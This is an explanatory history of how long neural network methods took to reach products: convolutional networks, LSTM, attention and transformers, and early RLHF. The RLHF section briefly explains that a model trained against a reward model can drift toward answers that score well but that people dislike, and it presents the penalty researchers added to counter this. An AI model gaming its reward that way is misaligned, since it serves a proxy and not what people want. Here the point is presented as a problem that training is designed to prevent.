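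That company was Google, whose image search team built networks similar to the winning one and found that they had twice the average precision of the other approaches it had tried, according to *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013). Google then bought the rights to the technology and adapted it to run on its own computers. The product manager's announcement, *Finding your photos more easily with Google Search* (Kulick, 2013), is dated 23 May 2013 and says the feature was available "starting today." People could search their own unlabeled pictures for sunsets, food or flowers. At first, the search worked only in English and for people with a Google+ account. In a later course for programmers, Google also dates the release to May 2013 and says the feature became part of Google Photos in 2015.

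The step from contest to product took about seven months, or "a little over six" by Rosenberg's count. Google already had most of what it needed, including software for training large neural networks and photographs that its customers had uploaded but could not easily search. The team began with about 2,000 classes and launched with only the 1,100 that the network identified most precisely. The banks had guarded against mistakes in a similar way by having people read the doubtful checks. Mistakes mattered less for Google than for a bank, though, because nobody loses money when the network mistakes a donkey for a dog, one of Rosenberg's examples.

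### Four years or twenty-four

The lags below are in years. The last column treats photo search as the first deployment with a known date for general image recognition, which means naming many kinds of everyday objects.

| Starting point | Check-reading cash machines (1993) | A tenth of US checks (late 1990s) | Google's photo search (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima's first reports, 1979 | 14 | up to 20 | 34 |
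| Zip code network, 1989 | 4 | up to 10 | 24 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | already in use | already in use | less than 1 |

Convolutional networks took 14 years by the default measure, from first statement to first deployment. For most of that time, nobody had a version that worked on real images. Once LeCun's group had one, a product followed in about four years, compared with six years between the *Nature* paper on backpropagation and its use against card fraud.

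The figure of less than a year is accurate but easy to misuse, because it measures only how fast one well-equipped company copied a method that had just won a contest, after other people had spent decades developing it. Rosenberg credits LeCun but dates the original networks to the late 1990s, perhaps with the 1998 paper in mind. Using that date would make the lag to photo search about 15 years instead of 24, and would put the invention after its first commercial use.

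Whether photo search belongs in the same history as check reading depends on how broadly the idea is defined. If the idea is a network of shared filters and pooling trained by backpropagation, it was first deployed in 1993, and photo search was a later application. But predicting in 1989 when computers would recognize the contents of ordinary photographs would still have required the longer figure, which runs to photo search. The zip code network had ten classes and learned from 7,291 small gray images. Google used about 5,000 images per class, or ten million for the 2,000 classes it started with. Rosenberg thought that running a network of that complexity on even one image would have been a momentous task ten years earlier. Finding faces and license plates was intermediate in difficulty, because the photographs were full-size but there were only one or two kinds of object to find. Companies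 were using convolutional networks for it several years before photo search.

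## Long short-term memory, from a 1991 thesis to speech and translation products

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a design for neural networks that process sequences such as speech and text. It lets a network keep information for hundreds of steps. In a 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analyzed the problem that LSTM solves. He and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in a journal in 1997. Google was using it to transcribe voicemail by July 2015, 18 years after the journal paper and 24 years after the thesis.

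### Why error signals fade

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, and its units' outputs at each step become part of the input at the next. Training treats each time step as a layer, so backpropagation runs from the end of the sequence to the beginning. Each step back multiplies the error signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's activation function.

If the two multiply to 0.9, then after 100 steps the signal shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original strength, so the network can learn almost nothing about how the start of the sequence affected the result. If they multiply to 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and the weights change far too much. Speech recognizers traditionally cut sound into slices of 10 milliseconds, so 100 steps cover only one second of speech.

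Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explained in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the error signal usually fades. The S-shaped curve from the backpropagation example has a slope of at most 0.25, so the product of the slope and the weight stays below 1 unless the weight is greater than 4. Larger weights don't generally help, because they push the unit toward the flat ends of its curve, where the slope is close to zero.

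### The memory cell

The signal keeps its strength only if the factor is exactly 1, so Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built a memory cell around a unit that passes its own value to the next step unchanged. Such a unit is hard to train by itself because the same incoming weight has to let useful inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out. The outgoing weights have a similar conflict. To resolve these conflicts, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, which are units with outputs between 0 and 1 that control what enters and leaves the cell.

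In the version that became standard, the cell's state s and output y at time t are

s(t) = f(t) × s(t − 1) + i(t) × g(t)

y(t) = o(t) × h(s(t))

The new information, g(t), is a weighted sum of the current input and the network's previous outputs, passed through a function that limits its size. The function h limits the size of the state in the same way. The input gate i sets how much of the new information enters the cell, the forget gate f sets how much of the old state remains, and the output gate o sets how much of the state reaches the rest of the network. Training adjusts each gate's own weights along with the network's other weights.

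If a cell's state is 0.8, the input gate is at 0 and the forget gate is at 1, the state will be 0.8 after 100 steps, whatever inputs the network receives in between. The error signal passing back through the cell also keeps its full strength, because the forget gate multiplies it by 1 at each step. With the forget gate at 0.999, about 90 percent of the signal remains after 100 steps.

### What the 1997 version could not do

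The 1997 cell had no forget gate, which is the same as fixing f at 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested it only on artificial tasks. In one, the network read at least 1,000 random numbers, two of them marked, and then had to give the sum of the marked two. After training on about 853,000 sequences, a network with 93 weights got all but one of 2,560 test sequences right. They left real data, including speech, to future work, so their paper doesn't qualify as the working form.

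Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote an earlier version of the 1997 paper in 1995 and used the method in a 1996 conference paper, *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*. The 1991 thesis has a weaker claim to being the first statement of the method. It analyzed the fading problem, and the 1997 paper also cites it on the limits of a memory unit without gates, so it may have contained part of the solution. But the gates made the unit usable, so 1995 is the better date.

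The 1997 version of LSTM had no forget gate, which became a problem when the input had no marked end. At 100 steps per second, a state that grows by 0.1 per step reaches 100 after ten seconds of speech. The squashing function h is practically flat at that point, so new information hardly affects the output. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that the 1997 version failed on continuous versions of standard test problems, as did every other algorithm they tried. With a forget gate, which lets the cell clear its own state, the network solved them easily.

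Speech networks also needed a separate label for every slice of sound during training, so someone had to mark where each sound began and ended. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) removed this requirement. In its method, CTC, the network gives a probability at each step to every label and to a "blank," which means no label. Merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks turns a series of outputs into an answer, so a, a, blank, b becomes ab. Training raises the total probability of all the series that produce the correct answer, whatever their timing.

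For an invented example with two steps, suppose the right answer is the single label a. The network gives a a probability of 0.6 at the first step and 0.7 at the second, and the blank gets the rest. Three series produce the right answer:

| First step | Second step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| a | blank | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| blank | a | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

The total is 0.88, and training would push it toward 1 without anyone having to say when the sound occurred.

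Graves and colleagues tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, where the task was to list the speech sounds in order. Their system's error rate was 30.5 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for a hidden Markov model, the standard statistical method at the time, which had about eight times as many parameters. A hybrid of LSTM and a hidden Markov model, without CTC, reached 31.6 percent at best, so most of the improvement on this test did not require CTC.

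LSTM's first clear wins against outside competitors came in handwriting recognition. In a contest at a 2009 conference on document analysis, entrants had to identify Tunisian towns from images of their handwritten Arabic names. *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the winning system, which combined CTC with a form of LSTM that scans an image in several directions. Its best network identified 93.4 percent of the towns correctly, compared with 89.4 percent for the best rival. The network worked directly from pixels and needed no features designed for Arabic. Graves and Schmidhuber, neither of whom could read Arabic, had already beaten an earlier contest winner with the same approach.

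### Google's speech products

The earliest securely dated deployment is Google's voicemail transcription. Danko (2015) announced in *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice* on 23 July that a system using LSTM had cut transcription errors by 49 percent. This figure measures the effect of a complete rebuild, which replaced a system based on a much older statistical method. Beaufays (2015) explains in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that the team also retrained the part that predicts likely word sequences, using voicemails donated by customers. Nobody has published how much of the 49 percent came from LSTM.

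Beaufays also writes that LSTM first went into Android's speech recognizer in May 2012, which would make the lag three years shorter. This date is probably wrong. According to Google's own account of its voice search, the company adopted ordinary deep networks in 2012, which have no recurrent connections. *Long Short-Term Memory Recurrent Neural Network Architectures for Large Scale Acoustic Modeling*, a 2014 paper by Sak, Senior and Beaufays, still presented the superiority of LSTM over those networks as a recent finding. Google may well have used LSTM in its recognizer before July 2015, though, so 2015 is best treated as the latest possible date for first deployment.

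Voice search followed within months. On 24 September, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), in *Google voice search*, announced that LSTM networks trained with CTC were handling voice searches in Google's app and dictation on Android phones. They gave no error rate, but the team's technical paper, *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, reported an 8 percent gain in accuracy over conventional LSTM models. CTC also made the recognizer faster, because the network could process sound in larger chunks and do its calculations less often. However, the network also learned to delay its output by about 300 milliseconds, because processing more of the sentence first made it more accurate, and the team had to fix this before launch.

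### Translation at Google and Facebook

Google's translation system used eight LSTM layers to process a sentence and eight more to produce the translation, connected by a component called attention. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced on 27 September 2016 that the system was handling all of Google's translations from Chinese to English, about 18 million a day. By bilingual raters' scores, it made 55 to 85 percent fewer errors on several major language pairs than the old system, which translated words and phrases largely independently. The test sentences came from Wikipedia and news sites and were probably easier to translate than much of what people type.

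Facebook completed its own switch the following year and announced it on 3 August (Meyer, 2017, *AI Techniques Now Power All Facebook Translations*). The company was translating 4.5 billion posts and comments a day in more than 2,000 language directions. According to Facebook's *Transitioning entirely to neural machine translation*, LSTM with attention raised scores by an average of 11 percent on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality based on overlap with human translations. That percentage can't be compared with Google's, because Google's raters judged quality directly.

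### Nine years or twenty-four

The lags in the table, all in years, depend more on the starting date than on the product. The last row starts from a 2014 paper by Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, which Le and Schuster cite as the origin of Google's approach to translation.

| Starting point | Google's speech products (2015) | Google's translation (2016) | Facebook's translation (2017) |
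|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis on fading error signals, 1991 | 24 | 25 | 26 |
| First report on LSTM, 1995 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Journal paper, 1997 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Forget gate, 2000 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| CTC, 2006 | 9 | not used | not used |
| LSTM for translation, 2014 | not used | 2 | 3 |

By the default measure, the lag is 20 years. The 2006 CTC paper is the best candidate for the working form for speech, because its method handled real recordings without hand-marked boundaries and Google's voice search built directly on it. Someone who considers CTC an optional refinement could choose the forget gate instead, but that was still being tested on artificial tasks. Translation didn't need CTC and had its own working form, which reached a product in about two years.

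### Why it took so long

Schmidhuber, in his histories of the field, attributes much of the delay to the price of computing. He estimates that computing became 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, which implies a tenfold fall every five years. The handwriting contest gives a rough idea of what this meant for LSTM. Graves entered three networks. The quickest to train, which also beat every rival, took about two days, making 49 passes through the data at about an hour each. If prices kept falling at the same rate, a computer of the same price in 1997 would have needed about 250 times as long, or nearly a year and a half. Training runs that long would have made the method very hard to develop.

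But cheaper computing alone would not have been enough. The 1997 cell breaks down on continuous input no matter how fast the computer is. Researchers found and fixed this fault in only three years, while computing was still expensive, so faster machines could have saved at most three years. CTC was also a new idea, which faster computers alone would not have produced.

Data was another constraint. TIMIT's training set has 4,620 short recordings. A decade after CTC, Soltau, Liao and Sak (2016), in *Neural Speech Recognizer*, trained an LSTM network on 125,000 hours of audio. They said this much data made it possible to recognize whole words directly, since most words are rare in a small collection. Few organizations without a popular speech product could have gathered that much audio.

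Companies also had to write software that could train and run such large networks. Sak, Senior and Beaufays (2014) introduced the first method for training LSTM networks across many machines. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) named heavy computing requirements and poor handling of rare words as the obstacles that had kept neural translation out of products. Google met the computing requirements partly with chips it designed itself. Facebook's early tests suggested that covering all its language directions would need a prohibitive amount of computing. New software removed this obstacle by making the models 2.5 times as efficient.

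These explanations apply to different parts of the delay. Missing ideas explain the years up to 2006 well, because LSTM could not yet transcribe unsegmented speech. They can't explain the next nine years, when the main ideas for speech were already in print. Computing, data and software explain that period much better, as does the state of the industry. Google's voice search did not use a neural network to model sounds until 2012, and replacing one kind of network with another was probably easier than abandoning a method that had been standard for 30 years.

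### A short period of dominance

LSTM lasted longer in speech than in translation. *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) describes a network with ten LSTM layers in the speech recognizer that Google put directly on its Pixel phones in March 2019.

LSTM took 22 years to spread to nearly all of Facebook's translation directions, and competing designs appeared before the switch was complete. By the time Facebook announced the switch, it had already launched convolutional networks for English to French and English to German, having taken them from research to production in less than three months. Google researchers had published the transformer, which would replace LSTM in translation, about two months before the announcement. By June 2018, within ten months of the announcement, Facebook's own researchers were using the transformer as a benchmark. *Scaling Neural Machine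 Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reported equaling its published accuracy after less than five hours of training on eight graphics processors.

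## Attention and the transformer, from translation research to search and chatbots

Attention is a method for combining information from all the words in a text, giving some more weight than others. Three university researchers introduced it for translation in September 2014, and Google's translation service was using it two years later. The transformer, a network built mainly from attention, followed in June 2017, and Google was using it to help rank search results by October 2019. Nearly all language models today are transformers, including those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

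### A weighted average of words

In the neural translation systems of 2014, an encoder compressed the sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. A vector long enough for a short sentence could not hold everything in a long one. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this limit with a network that kept a separate vector for every word of the original. Before producing each word of the translation, the network averaged those vectors using a new set of weights.

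The formula now in general use comes from the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), *Attention Is All You Need*. The network calculates three vectors for each word, using weights that it learns in training. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant to the word, the key represents the kind of information the word can supply, and the value holds that information. In symbols,

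Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The softmax function then turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total.

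In an example with invented numbers, the network is processing "bank" in the phrase "river bank flooded," and the query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). Each word's value is a single number that represents its connection with water.

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 10 | 6.65 |
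| bank | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| flooded | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 5 | 1.22 |

The result for "bank" is about 7.9, although its own value was 0. Later layers therefore receive the information that "bank" here means land beside water rather than a financial institution.

Without the division by √4, "river" would have a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67. Longer vectors tend to give larger scores, which would put almost all the weight on one word. The softmax function is nearly flat when that happens, so backpropagation would hardly change the network's weights. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why attention without the division did badly with long vectors.

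### Translation at Baidu and Google

Bahdanau and colleagues trained two networks to translate English into French, one with attention and one without, on sentences of up to 50 words. Attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training raised it to 28.5. The network with attention did as well on sentences of 50 words or more as on short ones, while the other did much worse as sentences grew longer.

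Moses, a standard program that translated phrase by phrase, still scored 33.3. Much of the gap came from rare words, because the networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences without unknown words, the attention network scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.2 to 35.6. The paper is a reasonable choice for dating both the first statement of attention and its working form, since it tested the idea on real text and Google built directly on it. For backpropagation, convolutional networks and LSTM, those two dates were at least ten years apart.

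The Chinese search company Baidu may have been the first to deploy attention. In *Baidu Translate*, Baidu's He (2015) reports that the company launched a neural system for Chinese and English on 20 May 2015, eight months after the attention paper. The description mentions an encoder and a decoder but not attention. However, for *Improved Neural Machine Translation with SMT Features* (He, He and colleagues, 2016), Baidu's researchers built their system on code published by Bahdanau's group, which included attention. The launched system therefore probably used attention too.

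Baidu's engineers had doubts about the launch, according to *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*, a China News Service report on a December 2016 talk by Baidu's Wu Hua. The old statistical system worked well, and researchers still disagreed about the merits of the new one. The neural system could not translate words outside its vocabulary and sometimes left words out. Baidu dealt with both faults by adding parts of the statistical method. On one Chinese-to-English test, He and colleagues measured scores of 29.6 for a statistical system, 30.6 for the attention network and 32.9 for the combination. Baidu also made translation tens of times faster and shrank the model to a seventieth of its size so it could run on phones.

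Wu contrasted these eight months with the 15 years that statistical translation took to reach an internet service. The comparison is not quite fair, because it counts from the first proposal of statistical translation but from a late, successful version of neural translation. *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System* cites a 1991 attempt at neural translation, and counting from that attempt would give a lag of 24 years.

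Google's own project began in September 2015. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, recalls that the team expected it to take three years but finished in 13.5 months, apparently counting to the second launch in November 2016. The service already had a method that worked, so speed mattered as much as quality. The new system at one point took ten seconds to translate a sentence, but two months later it took 0.2 seconds. Better algorithms and Google's own chips both contributed. In one test, the chips translated about 6,000 sentences in 384 seconds, versus 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors.

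Google started using its neural system for Chinese to English in September 2016 and extended it in November to translation between English and eight languages. These accounted for more than 35 percent of requests, according to Google's *Found in translation*. By August 2017 the system covered 97 of the service's 103 languages. Smaller services probably did not need specialized chips. In *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (October 2016), Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang compared neural and phrase-based translation in 30 language directions and concluded that neural translation was already fast enough for production with their own efficient software.

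### What the transformer removed

Google's 2016 system still relied on LSTM. A recurrent network handles one word at a time, so it leaves much of the capacity unused on chips built to do many calculations at once. The transformer has no recurrence. It applies attention among the words of the same sentence, as in the "river bank flooded" example, and calculates the results for all the words together.

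A recurrent layer needs 50 consecutive steps to process a 50-word sentence, while an attention layer needs a fixed number of steps, whatever the sentence's length. Attention also needs fewer operations in total when the sentence is short. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the number of operations grows as n²d for attention and nd² for recurrence, where n is the number of words and d is the length of each word's vector. For 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. With vectors of this size, attention loses its advantage once the text is longer than 512 words. Attention also connects any two words in one step, so the error signal does not have to travel back through every word in between.

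Dropping recurrence created a problem, because a weighted average ignores word order. "Flooded bank river" would give the same 7.9 for "bank." The transformer therefore adds a position-dependent pattern of numbers to each word's vector. It also runs several attention calculations side by side, because a single average blurs different relationships. Using one calculation instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9 points. The gain from parallel computing applies mainly to training. A transformer still generates text one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it.

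The table gives BLEU scores and estimated training costs from the 2017 paper. Costs are in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | English–German score | English–French score | English–German cost | English–French cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Facebook's convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
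| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The evidence is strongest for English-to-German translation. The base version beat every earlier system and used about a seventh of the training computation of Google's. The big version scored two points higher than the best earlier ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. For English to French, the base version did worse than Google's system. The paper gives inconsistent scores for the big version, 41.8 in the summary and the results table but 41.0 in the text. Both beat the best earlier single network, which scored 40.6, but only 41.8 beats the best ensemble, which scored 41.3.

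Google trained its 2016 English-to-French network for about six days on 96 graphics processors, or 576 processor-days. The big transformer took 3.5 days on eight processors, or 28 processor-days, about a twentieth as many. By Vaswani and colleagues' estimates, their processors were 3.4 times as fast, so the transformer's design accounted for roughly a sixfold saving. A year later, Ott and colleagues trained a big transformer on 16 machines and reached a score of 29.3 for English to German in 85 minutes.

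### BERT in Google Search

Google did not immediately use the transformer in its translation service. In December 2017, six months after the paper, Schuster still listed it under the heading "What's next from research?" The first deployment with a reliable date is in web search.

In 2018 Google published BERT, a transformer trained to fill in words missing from ordinary text. It uses the words on both sides of each gap, which helps it interpret words in context. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* announced that BERT would help rank the results of one in ten English-language searches in the United States. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019) dates the announcement to 25 October 2019 and says the change was being introduced gradually.

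Google's example was the search "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa." The old system missed the importance of "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. With BERT, the results were for Brazilians going to the United States. Google called the change its biggest improvement to search in five years but published no measurement of how much the results improved. It also gave an example of failure, in which BERT's best guess for the state south of Nebraska was a community called South Nebraska.

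Google's October 2019 launch came two years and four months after the transformer paper and about a year after BERT. Some company may have used a transformer in a less prominent product earlier, so October 2019 is best treated as the latest possible date for first deployment. The transformer also reached wide use with this launch, because Google handled billions of searches a day and the launch covered a tenth of its American searches in English.

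### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

Chatbots required a transformer that could generate text, as OpenAI's GPT models could. GPT-3, which the company described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the big transformer of 2017. In June 2020 OpenAI opened an interface that let outside programmers send GPT-3 a text and receive a continuation. Programmers had to apply and wait for access until OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. By then, companies had built writing aids and other products on the interface, but most people had no direct way to use the model.

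ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, was free and let users converse with it. It ran on a later model from the same family, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that it had gained more than a million users within five days.

Public products were already using the transformer in 2019, so the almost five and a half years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT overstate its research-to-deployment lag. Over the next three years, developers built larger models, trained them further and made a different kind of product. Size alone can't explain when ChatGPT appeared, because GPT-3 was already very large two and a half years earlier. It is hard to say how much of ChatGPT's success came from the new training and how much from its free, simple chat window, because OpenAI introduced both to the general public at once.

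### Fast weights in 1991

Schmidhuber traces the transformer to his own work in the early 1990s. In 1991 he described a pair of networks in which one learns to change the other's weights while the pair processes a sequence. He called these changing weights "fast weights." *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that this design is mathematically equivalent to attention without the softmax function.

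The "river bank flooded" example shows why. Without softmax or the division by √4, the result for "bank" is the sum of each raw score times its value, 4 × 10 + 0 × 0 + 2 × 5 = 50. A running total gives the same result. Multiplying each word's key by its value and adding up the three products gives (15, 5, 20, 0), and comparing this with the query gives 2 × 15 + 1 × 20 = 50. The running total serves as the fast weights. It stays at four numbers however long the text is, so its capacity is limited. With softmax, this shortcut doesn't work, so the network has to keep every word's key and value.

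The equivalence is exact, but it applies to a variant of attention, not the version in the 2014 and 2017 papers. Andreas Maier, writing as akmaier in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts that the 1991 work matters but credits the 2017 paper with a combination that made attention useful on real text. That combination included several attention calculations side by side, information about position, a training recipe and calculations that suited the hardware.

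If attention was first stated in 1991 rather than 2014, it took 25 years instead of 2 to reach Google's translation service. The working form would still date from 2014, so attention would resemble the older cases, in which a working version took a long time to arrive and a product followed soon after. The 1991 date is better if the idea is a learned memory of keys and values, but 2014 is better if it is a weighted average over the words of a text, because the 1991 scores do not add up to 1 and so do not produce an average.

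### Why the lags were short

The lags below are in whole years. The figure for Baidu assumes that its system used attention.

| Starting point | Baidu's translation (2015) | Google's translation (2016) | Google Search (2019) | ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weights, 1991 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 31 |
| Attention, 2014 | less than 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Transformer, 2017 | not used | not used | 2 | 5 |

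Backpropagation took 22 years to go from first statement to first deployment, convolutional networks took 14, and LSTM took 20. Attention and the transformer each took about two years to reach a Google product with millions of users. One likely reason is that the products already existed. HNC had to persuade banks to buy its fraud detector, whereas Google could replace part of a free service overnight, and its users had nothing to install or learn.

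Google also had the data and the computing power. Its translation data was 100 to 1,000 times as large as the public collections, and its English-to-French system used only 15 percent of the available data. Search also depended on Google's own chips, because the most complex models built with BERT were too demanding for its usual hardware.

The transformer may have reached products sooner because all eight of its inventors did the work at Google, where one of them, Łukasz Kaiser, had also worked on the 2016 translation system. But Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio developed attention at universities in Bremen and Montreal, and Google put it into a product slightly faster than it did the transformer. Baidu may have deployed attention even faster. OpenAI, rather than Google, first turned the transformer into a mass-market chatbot. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a company with a suitable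 product, data and chips can adopt a published idea quickly wherever it comes from.

Both ideas also benefited from advances made during the long delays before earlier ideas were deployed. Google added attention to an LSTM network in its translation service, which LSTM had taken 21 years to reach. By 2014, researchers already had working recurrent networks, fast graphics processors and software for training on them, so attention needed far fewer further advances before deployment than LSTM had in 1995.

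## Learning from human preferences, before and after it reached chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second network predicts people will choose. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form in 2017, and in 2022, five years later, OpenAI used it in language models open to the public. Its central formula dates from 1952, and Microsoft was using it to rank web pages by 2005.

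### Turning comparisons into scores

Most people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to give each a consistent mark. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to build a scale of measurement from many such choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that RLHF uses in 1952. Each item has a score, r, and the chance that someone prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

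P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

where exp(x) means e to the power of x. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the chance is 1 / 1.37, or 73 percent. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare these scores to chess ratings, where the gap between two players gives the odds of a win. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had in fact used the same model to rank chess players in 1929, so even 1952 is open to argument.

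In RLHF, a reward model, which is a network that gives each output a score, has to learn those scores from people's comparisons. Whenever a person prefers A to B, training adjusts the network to widen the gap in A's favor. The strength of the adjustment is 1 minus the probability that the formula gave to A, so the network changes most when it predicted the choice badly. If it scored A one point above B, the strength is 0.27, and if it scored B one point above A, the strength is 0.73.

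### Demonstrations, reward model, reinforcement learning

After its initial training, a language model continues text rather than following instructions. OpenAI's Jan Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a web page.

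*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three stages of OpenAI's remedy in detail. In the first, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, the model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and a reward model learns from the rankings. The third stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them so that nobody has to read each one, and the language model adjusts to earn higher scores.

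The reward model is reliable only for the kinds of text it learned from. Left alone, the language model can drift toward odd answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model:

R = r − β × log(π / ρ).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the model now gives that answer, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

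Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The original model gives A 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With no penalty, the best strategy is to answer A every time. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the best strategy multiplies the odds of A by exp(1 / 0.5), or 7.4, so A's share rises from 10 to 45 percent. With β at 0.1, it rises above 99.9 percent. A lower β raises the average score but lets the model move further from the original, toward answers that the reward model scores less reliably.

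### Tetris and the first preference learners

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch a program play and score its moves. The program learned to predict the scores and chose moves accordingly. By its third game of Tetris, it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists TAMER among the first methods to resemble modern RLHF. Like modern RLHF, TAMER learned a model of a person's judgment, but it used scores for single actions instead of comparisons.

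The first statement of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reasonably be dated to 2011, when Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a first paper on learning from preferences. Christiano and colleagues write that their own algorithm follows the same basic approach as that group's work. Akrour's group worked on small problems, and a researcher had to decide in advance which features of the behavior could matter. In 2012, Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short clips, much as Christiano's team later did, but a computer simulated the human answers.

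### Web search had half of it in 2005

Search engines have a similar problem to chatbots, since nobody can write down a formula for a good result. In *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data*, Joachims (2002) trained an experimental search engine on users' clicks. A user who skips the first result and clicks the second has in effect expressed a preference for the second. After a couple of hundred training examples, the engine gave one group of users better results than Google did.

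Microsoft used pairwise learning in a product. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network that gives each page a score for a given search. They used the formula given above for the chance that one page should rank above another, and they cited Bradley and Terry. Their data covered 17,004 searches with up to 1,000 pages each. For every search, people had rated one or more of the pages from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired pages with different ratings.

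Microsoft had deployed the method by 21 June 2005, when Linden (2005), in *MSN Search and Learning to Rank*, quoted the manager of its search engine as saying that it had a "brand new ranker," a neural network built with Burges. Linden was surprised, because neural networks were uncommon in web search. *RankNet*, a Microsoft retrospective by Burges, confirms that the method was the first of three generations of ranking methods the company shipped. RankNet was more accurate than its predecessor and trained in a couple of hours on one machine, instead of several days on a cluster.

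RankNet was effectively a reward model, and it was in public use 12 years before Christiano's paper. This complicates the usual account, in which learning from preferences went from alignment research into chatbots. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) also says that its approach to reward modeling came from earlier work on ranking, including the ranking of search results.

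But RankNet only sorted existing pages. It didn't learn to write pages that would score well, so it had no counterpart to the third stage of RLHF or to the penalty. Its pairs also came from ratings of single pages, while in RLHF people usually compare outputs directly. By 2005, products used scoring models learned from human judgments, but training a model to write outputs that score well still had to be made to work.

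### From robots to summaries

Christiano and colleagues tested the full method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The program never received the game's own score, so it learned a reward from the contractors' choices and trained to maximize it.

The robots needed 700 comparisons per task and did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The games needed 5,500, about five hours of work, and the results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, human feedback beat the same kind of training on the true score, because people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, human feedback never got the program past the first level. Each result with real people comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

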